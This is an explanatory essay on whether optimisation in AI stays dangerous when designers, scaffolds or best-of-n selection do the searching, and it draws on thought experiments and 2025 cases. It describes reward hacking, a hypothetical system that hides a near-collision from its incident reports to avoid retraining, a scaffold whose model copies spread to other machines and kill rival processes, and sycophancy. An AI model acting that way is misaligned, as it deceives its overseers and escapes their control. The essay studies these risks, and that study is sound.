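# Does AI optimisation stay dangerous when designers, scaffolds or output selection do it?

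## What the question is and where it comes from

Optimisation, or search, is any process that generates or considers candidates and keeps those that score higher on some measure. A chess program does this with moves, a plant breeder does it with seedlings, and natural selection does it without a mind. Some AI safety researchers expect a powerful AI to be dangerous because it will search for whatever actions bring about an outcome, and a strong enough search turns up actions that nobody wanted. One proposed solution is to move the search out of the AI. Human designers could do the searching while they build the system, a fixed program could organise a model's work from outside, or someone could draw many outputs from the model and keep the best one. Others think the search would still be dangerous if it were moved.

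Steven Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) states the worry briefly. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns as the human brain does, argues that an AI picking its actions at random would have practically no chance of founding a company and running it for years without help, or of inventing a new scientific paradigm. If an AI can do either, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice.

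Byrnes gives two explanations of how an AI could get its abilities. One is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, and then have the system do it. Byrnes thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get almost all their ability this way, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has something like desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. This is different from the ethical theory of the same name, though it is analogous to that theory's principle that people ought to base their actions on the consequences. Consequentialist optimisation means choosing actions or outputs for their expected or measured results.

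Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, works like this, and so does planning with a model of the world. Byrnes argues that such methods turn whatever aim their designers give them into a ruthless one. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximise the probability that the human is happy, so forcibly drugging the human scores well. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

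Byrnes does not think that sticking to language models avoids the problem. If they go on imitating, he argues, they will never get far past what humans already know, and someone will reach superintelligence by another method that uses consequentialist optimisation. Anyone who does get language models that far will do it by adding consequentialist optimisation to them. Either way, he expects the AI to end up ruthless unless somebody first invents a technique to prevent it. His *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026) describes a long argument over this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, share his expectation, but most people who study language models do not. The language model researchers who do fear a rogue AI would sooner blame race dynamics, careless programmers or bad actors.

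Readers of the February essay attacked the number two. One commenter asked where the argument was for imitation and consequentialist optimisation being the only ways to do impressive things. Byrnes conceded at once that conventional programming can do them too, though he doubts that it leads to superintelligence; if another general approach plausibly did, he added, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. The commenter came back with more routes:

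- An already clever model could think for a very long time and write excellent, well-behaved outputs, on which developers then train the next model.
- Programmers could build elaborate scaffolds, meaning conventional code with language models inserted wherever they help.
- Developers could search over mixtures of these methods with imitation and some reinforcement learning, looking for a mixture that does not produce sociopaths.

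Byrnes does not believe that any of these would keep making discoveries for centuries if left alone in a sealed box.

Byrnes argues partly from what he would have heard of, which is weak evidence because people mostly work on whatever already pays. But the commenter's list also adds less than it seems to, because each route on it still involves optimisation, at a different point and done by someone else. Somebody has to decide which of the clever model's outputs count as excellent, and somebody has to search for a scaffold that performs well. Byrnes's essay does not settle whether moving the optimisation matters, which is a separate question from whether he counted the routes correctly.

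### Three ways to find a fast route

Suppose a courier wants a fast route across a city she does not know. She can ask a taxi driver with twenty years' experience and drive as he would. She can follow her firm's checklist: take the ring road, avoid the high street after three o'clock, and cross the river by the north bridge. Or she can have a program generate a thousand random routes, estimate the journey time of each, and drive the one with the lowest estimate.

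Copying the taxi driver corresponds to imitation learning, in which developers train a system to predict what a person would do or write and then have it do or write that. The checklist corresponds to conventional programming. All three methods involve search, but only the thousand routes involve optimisation on the day of the journey. The driver learned his routes by trying them, and somebody at the firm presumably compared delivery times before writing the checklist. Those earlier searches were slower, and the people watching them could see when a shortcut was a bad idea.

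The program that estimates journey times is the evaluator, which is the program, learned model or person that scores candidates and so determines which survive. Its estimate in minutes is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the courier's goal of arriving early, legally and with the parcel intact. The route with the lowest estimate among ten random routes will probably be decent, but the lowest among ten million may well cut through a hospital's ambulance bay that the map lists as an ordinary road. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they select hard on the measure. The route through the ambulance bay is an unintended solution, a candidate that scores well but is not what the evaluator's makers wanted. AI researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

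Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one that the evaluator scores highest. The courier's program does this with n equal to 1,000. How well it works depends a lot on the base distribution, which is the range of outputs the model can give, with their probabilities, before any selection. A generator that turns left or right at random at every junction will mostly produce hopeless routes, while one that imitates taxi drivers will mostly produce sensible ones, so the evaluator has far fewer bad routes to reject.

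A scaffold is ordinary code around a model that decides what the model is asked, in what order, and what happens to its answers. The simplest example in *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the safety of such systems, is code that appends "Let's think step by step" to every question, which by itself improves the answers. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs from 2023, chained many calls to a language model around a stored list of tasks. For the dispute about optimisation, whether the code scores results and tries again matters more than its size. A procedural scaffold carries out fixed steps and stops, as the courier does with her checklist. A search scaffold generates many candidates, scores their results and builds on the best, as if the route program took its ten best routes, varied each a hundred ways and scored them all again. The two can look alike from outside, since both are a few hundred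 lines of code calling the same model.

### Unintended solutions and resistance to correction

The debate often runs together two things that can go wrong.

The process may return an unintended solution. *Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes a program, PlayFun, that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The harm in such cases lies in the output, so anyone who inspects it and sees the flaw can discard it. Problems arise when nobody inspects the output or when it is too complicated to judge.

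The other danger is that a system will resist correction. Such a system pursues its aim over time, takes into account that its operators might change it or switch it off, and acts to stop them. Besides searching, it has to carry an aim from one step to the next, represent its own situation, and have some means of acting on it. The courier's program does none of this; it draws candidate routes, scores them, prints one and halts. If a navigation system instead drove the van for months, earned reward for punctual deliveries and could edit its own incident reports, hiding a near-collision from the firm might score rather well, because the firm would retrain the system if it found out. The research group Dovetail draws a similar distinction when it describes agents as a special type of optimisation process that seems especially dangerous because agents are "trying" to bring changes about, whereas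 a ball rolling into a valley is not.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* treats scheming and the over-literal reading of instructions in separate chapters, but the February essay runs them together. To show that consequentialist methods are ruthless by default, Byrnes cites DeepMind's 2020 collection of specification gaming cases, in which programs exploit loopholes, as PlayFun did with the pause button in Tetris. These cases are good evidence that search finds loopholes, but much weaker evidence that a searching system will turn on the people who run it, because PlayFun had no operators in its world. That conclusion also requires the premise that a capable enough system will find its overseers among the obstacles to a high score. Byrnes does argue for that premise, but the Tetris case cannot establish it.

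Moving the optimisation outside the model may reduce resistance to correction, but it does little to prevent unintended solutions. If someone samples a thousand plans, keeps the best and shuts the computer down, no process is left running that could defend an aim. But a plan that exploits a loophole in the evaluator scores just as well whether a person or a model runs the selection.

Selection by hand also cannot filter on a difference that the evaluator does not notice. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers trainers who reward a model for behaving nicely. Behaviour that will stay nice looks the same to them as behaviour that is nice only until an opportunity for treachery comes up. Both kinds therefore grow at the expense of openly bad behaviour, and the ratio between them does not change. Byrnes is writing about training, but the same arithmetic applies when a person chooses among finished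 outputs.

### Counting selection in bits

Arguments about "strong" and "weak" search need a unit. The usual one comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Suppose all possible outcomes are ranked by preference, and p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the outcome a search process achieved. The process's optimisation power is then log₂(1/p) bits.

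Keeping the best of 1,024 equally likely candidates gives p = 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of optimisation power because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second-best of eight outcomes is achieved. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the power is 2 bits.

A closely related quantity, selection strength, measures how far selection from a model can raise an output's probability above its base probability. It is counted in bits, with one bit for each doubling. In best-of-n, an output can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore supplies at most log₂(n) bits, and raising that limit by one bit takes twice as many draws. The limit is just under 10 bits for the courier's thousand routes, about 20 for a million and about 30 for a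 billion.

A number of bits is meaningful only relative to a base distribution, so bits are useful for comparing amounts of selection from the same distribution but not much use across different ones. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the right default distribution is practically the whole problem, since getting the same taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. In the courier's case, 10 bits of selection over random turnings may give a worse route than one unselected suggestion from the taxi driver.

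Measuring optimisation also requires deciding whose work to count. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their optimisation once, while the machine had to optimise every game separately. The amount of optimisation that went into a given move therefore depends on where the count starts, and shifting optimisation from the machine to its programmers changes the amount attributed to each.

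*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates Byrnes's argument with a partly invented example, a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof. The model's probability of giving the correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training and 0.1% after imitating human text. It rises to 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation therefore supplies about 156 bits and the two later stages about 8 bits together. Imitation's share is 95%, a little below Byrnes's estimate of 99%, though the gap hardly matters with invented numbers. Byrnes says the balance could shift if developers scale up reinforcement learning, and that concern about deception should then rise too.

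Best-of-n can supply eight bits of selection. If we draw 357 answers from the unchanged model at the 0.1% stage, the chance that at least one is correct is about 30%, the same as for a single answer after all the later training. A reliable proof checker can then pick out the correct answer. The courier, with her thousand routes, can apply more selection than the later training did. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning may produce the same proof, but only reinforcement learning changes the model.

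## The case that the danger follows the search

An answer has the same flaws whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning produced it, and people who think that moving the search achieves little start from there. They have mostly argued through thought experiments that remove the things usually blamed for dangerous AI, such as a mind or a malicious aim, and leave only the selection.

### The Outcome Pump

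In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and it has no mind. If the user sets it to keep resetting until a coin lands heads, and then flips the coin, he sees heads. The pump produces this result without pushing the coin, by discarding every run of events in which the coin lands tails.

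The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, through a rule that Yudkowsky calls the future function. Suppose heads brings a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. A fair coin lands heads in half of all runs, but only 1% of those runs survive, compared with 99% of the tails runs, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The same method can get as much money as possible from a machine that produces random sums, without the user needing to know the largest sum it can produce. If $10 brings a reset with probability 99.999999% and $100 with probability 99.99999%, nearly every run is reset, but a $100 run is ten times as likely to survive as a $10 run.

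The pump is therefore a sampler that keeps drawing from the futures physics allows until one meets the user's request. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion draws, or 30 bits of selection. The pump breaks down if the user asks for anything too unlikely.

In the story, a man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The pump does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software, so he holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders and has the software identify the rest of her body. He then sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. He wanted her to live, but his function measured only her distance from the centre, which the explosion quickly increased.

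Patching the function does not help much. If the user rules out futures that scatter the building over a large volume, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which he presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. The button is meant to cover everything he forgot to specify by putting his own judgement into the score, but a burning beam kills him as he reaches for it. That future contains no button press, so it scores very well.

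Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks people miss this because they never consider plans they would find abhorrent, so a request to get someone out of a burning building sounds much safer than it is. He also describes a real case of the same mistake, which is better evidence than the hypothetical fire. Some early biologists expected selection for small subpopulations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, and this one arose without any mind looking for it.

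In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people had been citing it as a claim that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values, which he denies. The essay is about how complex those values are, and therefore how much would have to be built into an AI's goals. The same problem arises when someone runs a search outside the model. A language model may be able to explain at length why blowing up the building is a poor rescue, but if the code around it ranks plans by distance, the explanation won't affect the ranking.

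The explosion is not inevitable, though. If the man had asked only for a future in which his mother is outside, the pump would return such futures in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire crew gets her out in one run in a thousand and an explosion throws her clear in one run in ten million. The pump would then return the fire crew 10,000 times as often. The explosion becomes the more likely result only if the future function favours the extra distance by a factor of more than 10,000.

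Some readers of the essay have argued on similar grounds that the pump need not behave like a malicious genie. Others reply that the physically likely futures are not the ones a person would expect, since a slight local rise in temperature might set off a gas explosion, but no change that small would bring a fire engine five minutes early. Nobody can settle this for an imaginary machine. But the pump's danger depends on how steeply its function rewards extremes and on what the pump samples from, and both can vary widely between real searches.

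### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong (2014) argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that careful human inspection does not fix the problem with a crude score such as distance from a building.

He begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it so well that it can only design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan makes it real exactly as shown. The AI carries out every step honestly, so it can do evil only by choosing which worlds to show.

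It will design what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that looks irresistible and hides appalling suffering. He uses "inspection criteria" for everything the inspectors bring to judging a world, including their values, the hunches they follow up and any clever tests they devise. However thorough these criteria are, they are far simpler than a whole universe, so there is a lot of room for horrors they don't detect. He imagines a world that looks complicated and frightening at first but hints at something more. The further an inspector looks, the more she seems to learn about what makes a life good, and each doubt ends up strengthening her belief that the world is a good one.

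Armstrong then removes the AI from the thought experiment. The designer picked out the siren world, but that world would pass inspection whoever had picked it. An unconstrained search through all possible worlds that kept whichever did best on inspection would therefore find it without anyone intending harm.

A siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery to conceal them, so good worlds, which only have to be good, might outnumber siren worlds among the top candidates. Armstrong allows for this and describes a second kind of candidate, the marketing world, which need not hide any evil. It ranks highest at impressing the inspectors and may be terrible in every other respect.

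To show why such a world would win, he imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale that both know about. One looks after independent, happy people and does not compel them to do much. The other controls human-like puppets so well that no observer can tell they are puppets. The puppets will score higher because their owner can direct everything they do toward raising the score, while happy people do not spend their days showing possible observers that they are happy.

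Armstrong's argument depends on a difference between seeming good and being good at the very top of the ranking, which arises only if there is some trade-off between what the inspectors check and what they leave out. The puppets make such a trade-off plausible for any scale that outward behaviour can satisfy, but they do not prove that every scale has one.

Additional filters amount to one longer evaluator, because the search returns a candidate that does well on all of them together. Suppose we rank the worlds by a summary, run automated checks on those with good summaries, and have a person inspect whatever is left. In Armstrong's words, the search then optimises for "pass the summary, pass automated checking, seduce the inspector".

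Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks independently catches 99% of the flawed worlds that reach it, so one flawed world in a million passes all three. A search over a thousand worlds will then almost certainly let no flawed world through, but a search that considers a billion flawed worlds will let through about a thousand. In bits, finding a flawed world that passes one check takes about 6.6 bits of selection, and finding one that passes all three takes about 20, which is fewer than the 30 bits that a search over a billion worlds applies. Good worlds pass more often, so the checks do improve the typical survivor. They do less for the survivor with the highest score, which is why Armstrong prefers small searches, or ones that settle for any acceptable world.

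However, removing the evil AI changes more than Armstrong's story suggests. The AI used its extreme intelligence to find the siren world, whereas a blind search has to find it by drawing candidates. A world as intricate as the one he describes would be extremely improbable under any ordinary base distribution, and nobody will search all possible worlds. His argument makes it plausible that candidates able to beat the inspection exist, but it does not establish that a search anyone could run would reach them.

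### A text predictor writes a script

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story in which nothing searches when the model is used. A developer has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human has ever had, and has carefully limited it. Each pass through its network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no wants, no memory, and no information about the date or who is using it.

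The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When he asks for a better way, the model writes a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer's operating system. The script would prompt the model for ideas for getting paperclips, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

The developer reads the script and sees that he can explain it without a hidden motive. The model only had to recognise that models like itself can write simple programs, and estimate that trying many of them might bring in more paperclips than a single order. It did not have the right command for calling itself, so it made up a plausible one. In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the developer leaves the script alone and gets on with his work.

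Had he run it, it might have crashed, or placed a pile of unwanted orders. Veedrac also traces a worse possibility:

- One copy of the model infers from its instructions that it is part of a larger system, which is badly coordinated. It proposes measuring the time left and passing that on to later copies.
- To put this into practice, another copy has to rebuild the program that called it, so the program can now change its own workings.
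- Copies spread to other machines, using access commands that they find in the computer's history.
- One group of programs starts storing its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down.

By the end, a system that has developed around the model is pursuing paperclips with great skill, though the model itself is no more capable than before. The "tiger" in the title is the quality of the answers. Agents are the "teeth" because they are the easiest way for very good answers to do damage.

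Veedrac sees one difference from Yudkowsky's pump, which searches for the best future while it runs. In the paperclip story, the search happened during training, where it could not hurt anyone, and produced a model that gives unusually good answers. If Veedrac is right, finishing the search before a system goes into use does not guarantee safety, because the search can still put dangerous options within reach after it ends.

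The developer keeps trying to make himself safe. When he forbids the model to call itself, he gets a suggestion to call a different model. He then asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, and the advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology, which could kill everyone. Finally, he limits himself to helping existing technologies, but computers improve and someone else builds a dangerous AI. This last example is rather weak support for the thesis, because a human engineer who improved computers would have the same effect. It is about technological progress in general and has little to do with unintended solutions.

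The runaway branch also depends on the permissions each program has on the computer. A reader asked how one program could shut down others running beside it. Veedrac answered that they all run with the same permissions, so an ordinary command for ending a process would work. Separate permissions would block that step, and whoever writes the scaffold sets them.

### The common argument

The three stories have an argument in common:

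1. The evaluator's score differs in some way from what people want.
2. Some candidates exploit the difference, and they score higher than any acceptable candidate.
3. A strong enough search reaches those candidates.

It follows that a strong enough search returns an unintended solution. Who runs the search appears in none of the premises.

Suppose a fraction q of a model's outputs exploit the evaluator, and someone draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. The chance of drawing at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, that chance is 0.1% for a thousand draws, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. Any draw that includes an exploit ends with an exploit being selected, because exploits score higher than anything acceptable. The chance depends only on q and n, so it is the same whoever draws the outputs.

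The argument is valid, but each premise holds only under some conditions. The score and the goal can be the same, as when someone wants a valid proof of a particular statement. They can select as hard as they like for proofs that a proof checker accepts, provided the checker has no bugs. Yudkowsky's claim about needing an entire morality applies to wishes about the world at large, where side effects matter.

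The set of candidates must also be broad enough to include exploits. A commenter on Veedrac's post gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision, which might require dangerous capabilities but produces only a harmless number. Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, explaining that such a narrow domain leaves little room for optimisation. Searching for the shortest program that would get the measurement made is different, because programs can do almost anything when they run.

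Veedrac thinks that most broad domains are dangerous if the optimisation goes far enough, and gives the example of a baseball so well optimised for speed that it ends the world. The first commenter suggested that this is because human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow limits, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and pushing one quantity to an extreme tends to disturb others. This explanation is plausible for a baseball near the speed of light, but it gives no reason to fear a somewhat faster pitching machine.

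The weakest point is the phrase "strong enough". If a search fails to reach any exploits, a defender of the argument can always say that it was not strong enough, so the premise can hardly be false. The defender needs a more definite claim, that a search strong enough to be very useful is also strong enough to find the exploits. None of the thought experiments supports this claim. Yudkowsky divides genies into those that are safe to ask for what one should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", but he doesn't say how much the weak ones can do.

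No premise mentions who runs the search, but that choice can still affect whether the premises are true. Engineers who compare twenty designs by hand are searching with a very small n. They are also better evaluators than a distance function, because they are likely to notice if a design involves blowing up the building. A generator that imitates sensible people may have a much lower q than one that samples at random. The proposals for moving the search could therefore still work, but only if they improve the evaluator, make exploits rarer among the candidates, or get by with less selection.

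### Agency and plans that nobody carries out

One reader summarised Veedrac's post as claiming that the danger comes from optimisation power rather than agency, and that agency is "orthogonal to" (independent of) optimisation power. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway, and in another exchange described agency as a way of using power rather than a source of it. Dogs, for example, are agents, but people don't usually consider them dangerous for that reason.

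Another commenter called the claim of independence clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The commenter argued that people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as when drawing it up, so it is misleading to picture a finished plan to which somebody then adds agency. Veedrac replied that the story contains no finished plan, since the model produces each step when asked, and that being able to name a good next action is different from taking it. The commenter admitted to not having read the post very carefully but thought the objection still applied.

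Choosing well and acting can be separate. When a grandmaster whispers moves to a beginner, the grandmaster supplies all the skill and the beginner only moves the pieces. But the grandmaster has to see the board after every move. Byrnes's example of running a company for years is similar. A planner outside the company could help run it only if somebody kept reporting what had happened and asking what to do next, and the planner and the reporter together would then be pursuing an aim over time. A mathematical proof doesn't require this feedback. Veedrac's separation is therefore easy to maintain when the task ends with a written answer, but hard when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

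Another objection is that an unexecuted plan harms nobody. Nothing bad happens in the true ending of the paperclip story. Veedrac acknowledges that one could take this as a sign that systems without agency are much safer, since an agent trying to get its code run would not make it so easy to refuse. Being easy to refuse is a real advantage, because a person can stop the answer before it takes effect.

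A reader replied, half joking, that "someone is going to run that code", and quoted an announcement of a tool that let people operate a computer terminal through the language model GPT-3. The reader was right about people's habits, since AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared the following year. Veedrac did not want "don't run code from neural networks" to be the lesson, because text can influence the world in many other ways.

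A pause before execution also helps only if the person reviewing the output can tell what is wrong with it. Veedrac's developer can follow a few lines of shell script, but Armstrong's inspectors study their siren world as carefully as they can and still approve it because they don't see its flaws.

### What resistance to correction requires

When its premises hold, the argument establishes the danger of unintended solutions, but it doesn't show that anything will resist correction. Veedrac's model produces a worrying answer and stops, and the developer can easily ignore that answer.

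The Regret Button looks like a counterexample because the pump has no mind, yet the user dies before he can correct it. The future function penalises pressing the button, so his death raises the score by preventing a press. The candidates are also whole futures that include the user, whereas a search over proofs or delivery routes has no candidates in which he dies. Finally, the selected future happens without his approval. If the pump had only printed a description of it, he could have rejected it.

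The Outcome Pump needs no memory and no model of its own situation, because its time machine lets it sample what its user will really do. A real search can't do that, so it must either predict how its operators will respond or try actions on them repeatedly and learn from the results. A real system can therefore resist correction only if its actions take effect before anyone checks them, its score falls when the operators step in, and it can foresee or learn this.

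People who write about this danger usually start by assuming such a system. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence, takes its framework from Joseph Carlsmith's account of how agentic AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended. But the agent could also be the software that calls the model. In Veedrac's runaway branch, programs that keep running, store their results and rewrite themselves could come to meet all of these conditions, even though the model they call still has no aims of its own.

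## The case for leaving the optimising to human designers

Moving the optimisation to human designers is an obvious option, because they may consider few candidates, think of few that exploit the evaluator, and judge candidates better than a program would.

The person who wrote the checklist at the courier's firm probably compared about six routes, which is at most 2.6 bits of selection, and she did not draw them at random. Andy Matuschak, who has worked in design and engineering, writes that experts seem better at generating possibilities in the right "regions" and at quickly discarding those unlikely to work. He calls this anecdotal, but it would explain how people can design things in so few attempts.

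If one of her routes crossed the hospital's ambulance bay, she would drop it without being told to, even though the firm had asked her to compare only journey times. Byrnes's view of human nature gives some reason to expect this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that humanity's inventions came from the same consequentialist methods that he fears in AI, but he thinks evolution also gave people social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless.

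Designers also tend to know why their designs work. Engineers divide a complicated thing into parts and give each part an explanation simple enough to use. Someone working with a database, for example, thinks about rows and tables and rarely about how the disk stores them. When a part stops behaving as explained, an engineer knows where to look. A search that keeps whatever scores highest produces no such explanation. Somebody can try to write one afterwards, but the search did not favour designs that are easy to explain.

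Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives a formal version of the proposal. No real agent can take the best possible action at every moment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that is sure to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian instead proposed bounded optimality, a standard a program meets if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. They chose to optimise programs rather than actions because "it is over programs that designers have control". But the definition leaves open what the best program does once it is running. The best program for adding up a column of figures follows fixed steps, while the best one for chess almost certainly searches.

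### What designers leave running

Designers do at least three different things, and they do not all remove search from the machine.

A designer can write the solution directly. For example, a programmer can alphabetise a list of names with a routine called merge sort. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes first. The routine compares names, but it never generates and scores candidate lists, so it has no score to exploit. The programmer can prove that it will put every list in order, including untested ones. She may still make an ordinary mistake, such as misunderstanding a customer who wanted the list sorted by surname, but the routine does no search that could make the mistake worse.

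A designer can also write an optimiser that runs later. The programmers of a chess engine such as Deep Blue write a procedure for looking ahead through possible continuations and a function for scoring the resulting positions, and the engine does the searching during each game. If the function overrates some type of position, the engine will steer towards it. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless consequentialist AIs to play chess or design chips. A chess engine is safe mainly because it can only output chess moves. Being written by people adds little to its safety, since people could write the same kind of search for a system that moves money or sends emails.

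Finally, designers can select among trained systems by measured results. The developers of a language model do not write the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They set up a training process that searches over those numbers, produce several models, test them and release the one that does best. This is best-of-n with whole models as the candidates and a company making the selection. The developers mostly cannot reject a candidate because of something they saw in its mechanism, as an engineer could with a bridge, so they rely on test scores and their impressions from using the model.

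Writing the solution directly is the only way to take the search for outcomes out of the machine without replacing it with another blind search. A search is blind here if it keeps candidates for their results and nobody knows how they produce those results. The usual praise for engineering is mostly about solutions that people wrote and understood, but the developers of modern AI mostly write optimisers and select from their output. Two episodes from the spring of 2025 give some idea of how well they select.

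### The best of 27 models

A designer who picks the model with the highest test score should expect that score to be too high, even if the test is fair. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their analysis, a decision maker estimates the value of each option and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average. The highest one is more likely than the others to have been inflated by error, so the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

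Suppose three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options the average disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations. With thirty it is around two, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

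*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the curse applies even when the options are not equally good. The winner, the option with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. Since that error averages zero, the winner's overestimate averages at least zero.

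Chatbot Arena, a public website that began ranking language models in 2023, is a real example. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and reported that the Arena let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the variant they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta on the Arena's vision leaderboard brought the company's total to 43.

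Singh and colleagues could not see how Meta's variants had scored, so they ran a small experiment. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

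The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. At that noise level, the optimiser's curse gives these overestimates for the best of several equally good variants:

| Variants tested | Average overestimate (standard deviations) | Average overestimate (Arena points) |
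|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |

A company that tested 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 22 points without improving anything. A gap of 17 points was enough to put the identical copies four places apart. Choosing one model out of 27 is less than five bits of selection, so a small number of candidates does not guarantee an accurate result. The paper also simulates the effect and reports larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

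The overestimate is largest when the variants are equally good, because when they differ, the best one is more likely to win on merit. Differences between the options help less than Smith and Winkler first thought, and in 2007 they published a correction to an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best option wins 92% of the time. Meta's variants presumably did differ, so some of any gain from choosing among them would have been real, at least in the sense that voters liked the chosen model more.

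The optimiser's curse differs from an unintended solution in that the winning variant may be as good as the others, and only its score is wrong. Testing the winner again on fresh votes would remove the bias in its score. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls an extreme score towards the average, and further the noisier the score is.

This correction often leaves the choice unchanged, but a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example where it changes the choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of their contents. One is labelled 50, and that estimate is exact. The other nine estimates can be wrong by almost 20 either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, so anyone who takes the one marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds. A developer choosing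 between a well-tested old model and nine hastily tested new ones faces much the same choice.

Fresh votes do not help if voters favour the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Retesting that model on Arena-style questions would only confirm the higher score.

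Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta. This matters little for the test with identical copies, which is easy to repeat, but more for the count of private variants, which depends on whether the contributors identified anonymous models correctly. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit private testing to, for example, three variants at a time. If a company tested only three in total, the 22 points would fall to about 9.

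### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update and decided to release it. Different things went wrong in the training and in the release decision.

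OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several signals to reward their responses. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. This change and several others had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

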